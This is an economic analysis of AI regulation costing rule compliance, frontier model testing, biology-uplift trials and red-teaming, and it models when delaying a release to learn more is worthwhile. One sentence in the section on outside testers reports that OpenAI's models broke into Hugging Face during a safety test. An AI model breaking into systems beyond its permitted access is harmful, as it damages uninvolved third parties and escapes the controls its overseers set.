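The official summary of the final rules compares them with two alternatives, as agencies in California must. These are the figures in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*:

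| | Cost over ten years | Benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Less strict alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Final rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

The final rules appear to cost less than the less strict alternative and bring more benefits than the stricter one, which is hard to believe. The agency seems to have updated the figures for its own rules but not for the alternatives. It also gave the stricter alternative the same benefit as its original proposal, because it had no data on what stricter rules would add. The table therefore can't show whether a somewhat stricter or looser rule would have been better, which is what an economist would most want to know.

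An estimate that leaves out benefits also leaves out any benefits lost when rules are narrowed. When the agency narrowed the automated-decision rules, the estimated cost fell by hundreds of millions of dollars, while the measured benefit stayed at zero. Members of the public told the board that employers could now exempt themselves by certifying that a person was involved in their decisions. If they are right, some job applicants lost a protection, and the estimate does not include that loss.

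### A reporting rule for fifteen companies

Officials face a different problem when a rule covers only a few frontier developers. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train very large models or acquire very large computing clusters to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days (AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024)). The department estimated that complying would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that the rule would apply to between zero and 15 companies.

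The department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for 15 companies, which is about 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. It didn't convert the hours into dollars. At the $91.14 an hour that California used for software developers, they would cost about $456,000 a year.

Industry groups, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, replied that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, who estimated a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. If all 15 companies paid the highest figure, the rule would cost about $12 million a year, roughly 27 times the cost at California's wage.

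Even an error that large might not change the decision about the rule. If a life is valued at $10 million, a rule costing $12 million breaks even if it prevents slightly more than one expected death a year. The companies it would have covered spend far more than $12 million on a single frontier model. Better estimates of paperwork costs matter more when a rule covers 52,326 businesses than when it covers 15. For frontier developers, the larger costs are likely to come from testing models and waiting to release them.

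The department had not finalized the rule by November 2024, and the executive order behind it has since been repealed, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

### Europe's costs and savings

The European Union and the United Kingdom have also estimated what AI rules would cost. The European Commission paid for a study of the EU's AI Act, completed in 2021 by Andrea Renda and colleagues, mainly at the Brussels think tank CEPS. They took an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and added up the cost of meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, from keeping records to testing for accuracy. The total was €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost.

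The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, published a much more pessimistic estimate the same year. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the think tank had misread it. The 17% figure was for a company that did none of the required work, and many companies test their systems and keep records anyway. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of all AI. If high-risk systems account for 10% of spending on AI, a 17% increase in their cost raises total spending by 1.7%. This convincingly answers the claim about investment, although the share of high-risk systems was a forecast.

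In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI, which it expected to save businesses €5 billion and public administrations €1 billion by 2029. The AI part, the AI Omnibus, would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and drop some smaller duties. The Commission expected companies to save €222.75 million a year from the removal of one of these, the duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

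The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that the Commission counted companies' savings but ignored any losses. The proposal would replace the legal duty to train staff in AI with encouragement from governments, which would almost certainly cost them money. Staff who get less training may also make more mistakes. The Commission's own guidelines call for officials to check that savings don't reduce a rule's benefits. The Commission had already said that the changes were technical and too narrow to need a full impact assessment.

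Extra costs for regulators can outweigh a small saving for companies. The Commission proposed that companies that judge their own AI systems exempt from the high-risk rules should no longer have to enter those systems in a public database. It estimated that this would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. If regulators had to hire two more people at €75,000 each to find systems that the database would have listed, the €150,000 cost would exceed the saving.

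The AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in June 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as toys will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay saves money for companies that had not yet prepared. Companies that had already hired staff and written their documents can't recover what they spent, and some will have to pay to keep those documents up to date until the rules apply. People rejected by a faulty hiring system in the meantime lose whatever protection the rules would have given them. A full estimate of the delay's costs and benefits would include all of these effects.

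### How accurate are estimates made in advance?

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork in 2018. Rinehart reports that 76 of them didn't convert hours into dollars. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the personal judgment of the analyst in charge and missed large errors in their internal reviews.

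In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared agencies' forecasts with actual results for more than two dozen rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. The forecasts overestimated total cost more often than they underestimated it. Sometimes companies found cheaper ways to comply than regulators had expected. In other cases the rule had less effect than expected, so both its costs and its benefits were lower.

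That finding may not apply to AI rules. A factory that has to cut pollution can look for a cheaper filter, but writing a risk assessment mostly takes people's time. However, a company that drafts its assessments with AI might soon need far fewer than 120 hours.

Rinehart suspects officials underestimate the hours that compliance takes. In early 2025 he asked three AI systems to take the role of a compliance officer and estimate the work required by the California and Commerce Department rules.

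| Hours per firm | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Commerce Department reports, first year | 333 | 380–1,140 | 280 |

He concludes that official estimates are systematically too low, though he calls all such figures "heroic". The table supports this conclusion best for the later years of risk assessments, where all three systems estimated more hours than officials did. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimates were often lower than the official ones.

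The AI systems may also have estimated something different. Behnke and colleagues counted only the work that the new rules required beyond existing law. A compliance officer asked how long a risk assessment takes would probably count all the work, and 400–580 hours is a reasonable estimate of that, since a full assessment takes several people months to complete. The systems had no records of actual hours, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence.

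Rinehart's ten-year totals contain a separate mistake that makes them about ten times too high. Using the official costs for each year and a 2% discount rate, he puts the present value of the costs at $4–7 billion for California's risk assessments and $18–28 billion for its automated-decision rules. But the risk assessments cost $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to only $486–765 million before discounting and about $460–710 million at 2%. The automated-decision rules come to $1.9–2.9 billion.

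Rinehart prefers to assume that every business covered by the privacy law has to comply. That puts the ten-year costs at 2% at about $0.8–1.2 billion for risk assessments and $3.2–4.9 billion for automated decisions. If Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours required were also right, the risk assessments would cost $4.8–7.5 billion. The guess about hours therefore changes the cost of risk assessments about sixfold, much more than the choice between California's three scenarios does.

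California will soon be able to check some of its assumptions. By April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027. The reports will show how many businesses needed an assessment and whether it was reasonable to assume one per firm. But businesses don't have to report how long the work took, so the 120-hour estimate will remain untested unless somebody asks them.

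## What does it cost to test and audit a frontier model?

The cost of evaluating a frontier model has four parts. The first is designing the test, and the second is running it, which takes computing power and sometimes paid experts or volunteers. The third is giving outside testers access, where they are used. The fourth is any disruption to the developer's business, such as a delayed release.

### Designing the test

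METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It paid skilled people to do the same tasks to find out how long they take. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein says he thinks this cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, but that creating the tasks is the most expensive part. Both costs rise as models improve, because only long, hard tasks still challenge the best models, and the people who can do those tasks charge more and fail more often.

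Tests of hacking ability can require expensive information about software flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the testing company EquiStamp has been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, says the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2–4 million, and each would become much less useful as a test once it was public.

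### Running the test

Running an existing benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, is much cheaper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, including coding and web browsing. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), this cost about $40,000, which is about $500 for each model on each benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) calculates that testing one agent on most of these benchmarks costs a median of about $800, though the most expensive run on a single benchmark cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software engineering benchmark can cost more than $2,200.

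However, the scores from a single run depend a lot on chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared agents that scored higher with cheaper ones that scored lower, and in 27 of 35 comparisons the difference in scores was too small to be statistically reliable. Running the $40,000 exercise eight times would cost about $320,000.

Testers also have to decide how long a model may keep trying. They usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models with between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens for each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, and with 50 million they managed tasks of about 14 hours. A regulator who saw only the first result would badly underestimate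 the danger.

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, running 78 tasks ten times each would cost up to $9,750 with the smaller token budget and $195,000 with the larger one. Even the larger sum is cheap for a big developer, but longer tasks cost more. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week requires billions of tokens, so a single attempt would cost at least $5,000 at the same price.

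Ndzomga found a way to save money by keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, which earlier agents passed 30–70% of the time. This cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% and mostly preserves the ranking of the agents. It predicts their actual scores less well, especially for agents built with unfamiliar software. A customer choosing between two agents may need only the ranking, but a regulator needs to know what a model can do, such as whether it could hack into a hospital, which is hard to tell from a ranking.

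Spending more doesn't guarantee a better test. On one benchmark, an agent that cost $2,828 to run solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another that cost $1,686 solved 57.6%. A rule that set a minimum testing budget could therefore encourage wasteful spending.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model do something dangerous, costs more because people do the work. Developers rarely publish what they pay for it, so estimates have to start from hours and wages. The Decoder reports that METR assumed $150 an hour when it priced skilled AI research work. At that rate, 20 specialists working for two weeks would cost $240,000.

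### A $1.9 million experiment

The most expensive evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, while the rest had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, both groups attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

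*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, but the people with AI got further on most of the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

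The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR (2026). Four people worked on it for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would add little to the total. METR argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them.

### Which test is worth its burden?

Developers in the European Union already have to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models, and EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. In the *Science* article *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain how this principle could apply to evaluations. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which enforces the evaluation duties, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

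They propose that an evaluation should pass three tests:

- **Suitability.** It must give useful information about the risk. A useful evaluation is realistic, detects meaningful differences in ability, measures something relevant to the danger and follows sound scientific methods.
- **Necessity.** No other evaluation may be at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the money and time needed to design and run the evaluation, and any intrusion into the developer's systems or business.
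- **Balance.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the information gained, given how risky the model seems and how much the developer can afford.

The Virology Capabilities Test and Active Site's trial are two examples of evaluations of the risk that AI will help a novice make a virus. The first is a set of questions about laboratory problems, and METR estimates that it cost $0.4 million to create.

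| | Virology questions | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic? | No, the work is all on a screen | Mostly, though participants had only eight weeks |
| Detects differences? | Poorly at the top, because AI already beats most experts | Only large ones, because so few people finished |
| Relevant to the danger? | Tests knowledge but not skill with equipment | Covers the main steps of making a virus |
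| Reusable? | Yes, for every new model | Partly, but each round needs new participants |

The questions were enough while AI did worse than experts. A model that couldn't answer them was unlikely to be much help to a novice, so also requiring a $1.9 million trial would have failed the necessity test. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't show that a novice could do the work with the model's help, so the trial became necessary.

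Mougan and colleagues recommend this kind of sequence, in which testers start with a cheap evaluation and move to an expensive one only if the first can't rule out the danger. In their hacking example, the cheapest of three tests shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so only a model that passes needs a harder test. In biology, testers can also add a step between asking questions and running a laboratory study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices working only on computers, which avoids the cost of equipment and materials.

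Whether the trial passes the balance test depends on what people do with the results. If a life is valued at $10 million, the trial breaks even if it leads to decisions that prevent about 0.2 expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results. But they also saw one another's forecasts, so the results may not explain all of the convergence.

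The information also goes out of date quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and today's models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the current danger. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. At the first trial's price, that would cost $3.8 million a year, or $760,000 per developer if five shared the bill.

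Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single scale exists for comparing the information from different evaluations. A regulator could follow all their steps and still have to make a judgment that a developer would dispute.

### Letting outsiders in

An outside tester needs access to the model, often before its release. Axios reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. Many share a single connection that limits how much they can use the model, so they can't run large tests in the time available. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says developers grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This affects auditors' independence. Limited access also raises the cost of testing. A team that costs $240,000 for two weeks is poor value if it spends half that time waiting for the connection.

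Giving testers better access would also raise developers' costs, because they would need to provide more computing power, assign engineers to help, and protect their secrets. Some tests require access to a model's internals, which developers will guard more closely than an ordinary connection to the model.

Testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. The full cost of testing includes the secure systems needed to prevent such break-ins and the expected damage when those systems fail.

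### A rough bill for one model

The next table combines the figures above into a possible bill for testing and auditing one model. The audit figure comes from the California privacy regulator's estimate of a first cybersecurity audit at a company with over $1 billion in revenue. An audit of a frontier developer could cost much more or less.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs each | $36,000 |
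| Hacking tests with a large token budget | $195,000 |
| Two weeks of expert red-teaming | $240,000 |
| One laboratory trial | $1,900,000 |
| One compliance audit | $362,500 |
| Total | About $2.7 million |

A developer that released five models a year but needed only one trial and one audit would spend about $4.6 million, less than a quarter of the $20 million per developer assumed in the earlier audit example. This figure excludes the cost of the developer's own staff, designing new tests and any delay. In the audit example, each day of delay cost users $20 million, more than four times the developer's total spending on testing and auditing.

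Testing on this scale is cheap compared with training. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, at roughly $100 million in 2023. The $2.7 million testing cost is less than 3% of that, and the largest current models have probably cost far more to train. The testing cost is also about 0.5% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the heaviest state duties begin.

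Official cost estimates for frontier rules are limited. The proposed federal reporting rule was estimated to require about 333 hours per company, but that figure covered reports and not the tests themselves. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's law, does not estimate what developers would pay. That cost would be hard to estimate because the law requires each large developer to follow its own safety framework, and the cost depends on what the developer commits to in it. Anthropic told the committee that the law would formalize what it and many other developers already do, which implies a small additional cost for them.

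The law's penalties could affect what developers promise. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it had promised a $1.9 million trial, skipping the trial and paying one fine would cost less than running it, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. If it had not promised the trial, it could avoid the cost of both the trial and the fine.

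Public testers have much smaller budgets than the companies they test. The compilation of grants cited earlier lists $159 million from AISI over several years. The full amount would pay for about 80 laboratory trials, but AISI has many other dangers to study. Developers' testing budgets are mostly unknown.

### Why laws exempt small developers

Most of this cost is fixed regardless of the developer's size. A laboratory trial needs as many participants for a model with 10,000 users as for one with 100 million. The $4.6 million yearly program would cost a developer with $50 million in sales about 9% of its revenue, but a developer with $5 billion in sales only 0.09%. If every developer had to pay it, some small ones would close or sell themselves to larger rivals.

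Lawmakers use a computing threshold to identify the most capable models and a revenue threshold to identify the companies that can afford the duties. California still requires developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a short report on each frontier model and to report serious incidents.

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose crossing $500 million in revenue brings duties that cost $4.6 million a year, and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need $23 million of extra revenue to cover the cost, so a company at $495 million might prefer not to grow. This matters little for a developer whose revenue doubles every year, since it would add that much in less than a month, but it could matter more for one that is growing slowly. Splitting the business wouldn't avoid the duties, because California counts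 the revenue of affiliated companies together.

The computing threshold may be easier to avoid. A developer planning to use slightly more than 10²⁶ operations could shorten the training run and lose little capability. It could also use the computing power after training, by running the finished model longer on each problem. This computing does not count toward the training threshold, and AISI's hacking tests show how much it can improve a model's performance.

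Computing gets cheaper over time. If its price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $25 million in 2027, and a threshold based on computing power would cover smaller and smaller developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The revenue threshold in California's current law protects small companies more directly, but it exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the heaviest duties.

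Business groups made that objection to SB 53. They argued that the law should focus on the risk of the model instead of the size of the developer, and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a highly capable model with a relatively small team. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The objection is right about risk, but finding out which small developers have dangerous models requires testing them, and the threshold is supposed to spare them that cost. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring cheap screening tests for every model and expensive tests only for those that do well in the screening. Governments could also pay for the expensive tests, or developers could share them.

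### Waiting until AI can do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the legal think tank LawAI, suggest that some duties should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this an automatability trigger. The two say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI, and they intend the proposal to appeal to both sides.

Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. The law would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to:

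- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- be available to every regulated company on fair terms;
- produce a summary that people can easily check.

At that price, an evaluation would cost 1/190 as much as Active Site's trial. A trigger would limit the cost for all companies, whereas a threshold spares only those below it. With a trigger, software companies would also know that there will be a market for cheap compliance tools.

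The accuracy requirement could be very hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no mistakes. There are far fewer frontier models than that, and establishing which ones are dangerous is expensive. Even Active Site's trial couldn't show whether AI raised novices' chance of success by 50%, because the plausible range for the effect ran from a decrease of about 25% to an increase of 162%. The Secretary would have some discretion, but a strict Secretary might never bring the law into effect.

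O'Keefe and Frazier recognize that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools to test for them. Suppose ten developers would each spend $4 million a year on manual testing until automated tests are available. Waiting a year for automation, instead of testing manually, would save $40 million. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, as in the earlier audit example, waiting is worthwhile only if going without testing for that year raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 1 in 250,000.

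Automation also can't remove every cost. AI can draft reports and run benchmarks, and some developers already use it for red-teaming, but it can't shorten a waiting period set by law or replace the people in a laboratory trial. The testing tool could also be dangerous, because someone could use its scores to train a model to design pathogens better. A trigger therefore suits duties such as routine reports and standard benchmarks better than the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk.

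## When is it worth delaying a release in order to learn more?

Testing a frontier model costs a few million dollars, but waiting for the results can cost far more. Economists use two ideas to decide whether the wait is worthwhile. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when people know more before they make it. Option value is the benefit of putting off a hard-to-reverse choice until more is known.

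### Would any result change the decision?

Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case releasing it brings the public $10 billion in benefits. It has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 billion in losses. A perfectly accurate test costs $100 million and takes a month. If the model is harmless, the month's delay costs users $500 million.

| Decision | If harmless (90%) | If flawed (10%) | Expected result |
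|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$10 billion | −$50 billion | +$4 billion |
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Test, then release only if harmless | +$9.4 billion | −$0.1 billion | +$8.45 billion |

Testing first is worth $4.45 billion more than releasing now, and the whole gain comes from the 10% of cases where the test stops the release.

A test that can't stop a release is worth nothing. With these numbers, releasing the model makes sense as long as the probability of a flaw is below 1 in 6. Suppose a bad result on a less accurate test would raise that probability only from 10% to 15%. The developer should then release the model whatever the result, so running the test would waste time even if it were free. A perfect test is also worthless if the developer has already decided to ignore it.

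A perfect test can also cost more than it saves. If the probability of a flaw were 1%, the test would prevent $500 million of expected losses, but the test and the delay would cost about $595 million.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can undo the harm. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model after only $2 billion of losses, releasing now and watching for trouble would be worth $8.8 billion, slightly more than testing first.

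In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the release despite pressure from competitors. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. The tests were still worth considering in advance because a worse result would have changed the decision. Anthropic's own policy would then have required it to add safeguards, deliberately weaken the model or postpone the release further.

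### Why a risky technology might spread slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may cause a disaster. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

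A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the dangerous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is dangerous, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back to the old technology. The loss if stuck is the present value of the damage plus the output the old technology would have produced, minus the output the new one still produces.

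In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is 50%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. A disaster would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and the sectors facing the least damage switch to the new technology first. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. The next table applies their formula to two versions of the new technology.

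| Years until it is best to switch | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safest sector | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| Most dangerous sector | 43 | 59 |

A technology that improves faster should be released sooner in the safest sectors but later in the most dangerous ones. Waiting makes more sense in dangerous sectors partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. For example, a model that is better at finding flaws in software is more useful to criminals as well as to security teams. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value far in the future, so starting a few years late loses only a small part of it.

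This result depends on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. When damage grows by 3.8% a year, discounting at 4% barely reduces it, so even very distant losses strongly affect the decision. At a 7% discount rate, the same formula implies that the most dangerous sector would switch after about 28 years with the slower-improving technology and 20 years with the faster one, so faster growth justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The conclusion that adoption should be gradual is more robust, since it holds at both discount rates.

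Companies left to themselves switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, the damage to a sector would be four times its output, but a company counts only half of that. The most dangerous sector then switches after about 30 or 40 years instead of 43 or 59. Companies may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would therefore be among the first to adopt it.

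A tax on using the technology can correct this if regulators set a different rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. A single rate slows adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. If regulators can't set separate rates, they can temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm, and lift the ban once a disaster looks unlikely enough. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation as long as companies ignore part of the damage. Regulators need to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but not the exact damage in each. The EU made a similar judgment in its AI Act, which classes some uses, such as hiring, as high-risk.

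The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, a ban also stops learning in the sectors where learning matters most.

### Trying it on a few users

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that people learn from use. A developer can release a model to everyone at once or first beta test it with a limited group of users. A bigger test is more likely to reveal any harm but also causes more of it. After the test, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone or withdraw it.

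An example with invented numbers shows how a developer's choice can differ from the best one for society. A model has 100 million potential users, each of whom would gain $100 from it. The harm to other people is equally likely to be $50 or $250 per user, so the expected harm is $150 per user. A test with one million users would show whether the harm is $50 or $250.

Releasing the model to everyone would lose society $5 billion in expectation. Testing it first would cost $50 million, but there is a 50% chance the test would show that a full release is worth $5 billion. Testing first is therefore worth about $2.45 billion.

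Now suppose the developer charges each user the full $100 and bears only a fifth of the harm. It expects to bear $30 of harm per user and make a profit of $70, so it releases the model to everyone immediately. It has no reason to test, because it would still make $50 per user even if the harm turned out to be $250.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that making the developer pay for all the harm it causes works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But a developer that expects only $80 of harm per user would still expect to make $20 on each, so it would release the model to everyone.

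The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. A tax of $150 per user would prevent the immediate full release, but it might not lead to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects good news from a test, so it would test on too many people. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

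Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-step rule. The regulator first allows a full release or, if the risk is high enough, limits the number of test users. It then uses the test results to approve the model or order its withdrawal. In their model, this rule gives the best outcome whatever the developer believes, because every optimistic developer will test on as many users as the limit allows. Unlike damages paid afterwards, the rule also works when the developer could not afford to pay for the harm.

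Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, in which the company gave its Claude Mythos model to a limited group before any wider release.

The case for the two-step rule depends on trusting the regulator's judgment. Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to measure how well off society is, and they assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule keeps a good product from the public. They also mention the danger that large companies will influence regulators for their own benefit.

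The second step also requires that the developer be able to reverse the release. Otherwise, the regulator can only allow the full release or forbid it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't take back the copies.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A regulator could not use a trial release to find out whether a model would kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He takes up the separate question of how much to spend on safety in his later paper.

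In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a percentage, g, and brings a probability of extinction, δ. Society should stop when

v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for an average American today. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk, society should use it until v reaches 10. As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption, so they become less willing to gamble.

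The curvature of utility, θ in Jones's model of safety spending, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if the curvature is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3.

| Curvature | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
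| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ falls to 5. That is already below today's value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

In his second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk worth taking in four cases. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

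| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When the curvature is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit. In Jones's units, a year of life today is worth 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. With a 1% discount rate and a 1% yearly chance of dying, all future years add up to 325 with ordinary growth, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Moving to 10% growth would therefore add only 17 to the 325 that society would be putting at risk, which justifies a risk of at most 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

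Longer lives are different because an extra year is worth about as much as any other year. Halving the death rate raises the total with 10% growth from 342 to 458, and raises the acceptable risk to 29%. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore reasonably accept a much greater risk than someone who expects it only to make people richer.

When Jones gives future generations much more weight, the acceptable extinction risk at a curvature of 2 is only 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption alone, but 91% if it also lengthens lives. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

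### What does a year of waiting cost?

Jones's cutoffs compare using AI with never using it. Even if the cutoff is 29%, society might do better to delay an AI with a 20% risk and make it safer first. Jones notes this but doesn't calculate how long to wait.

His second model can give a rough answer. The table shows how much a one-year wait would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, assuming a curvature of 2, 10% growth from AI, and consumption that keeps growing by 2% during the wait.

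| Risk if society uses AI now | Reduction needed if AI only speeds up growth | Reduction needed if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 points | 0.64 points |
| 4% | 0.12 points | 0.58 points |
| 20% | AI is too risky to use | 0.26 points |

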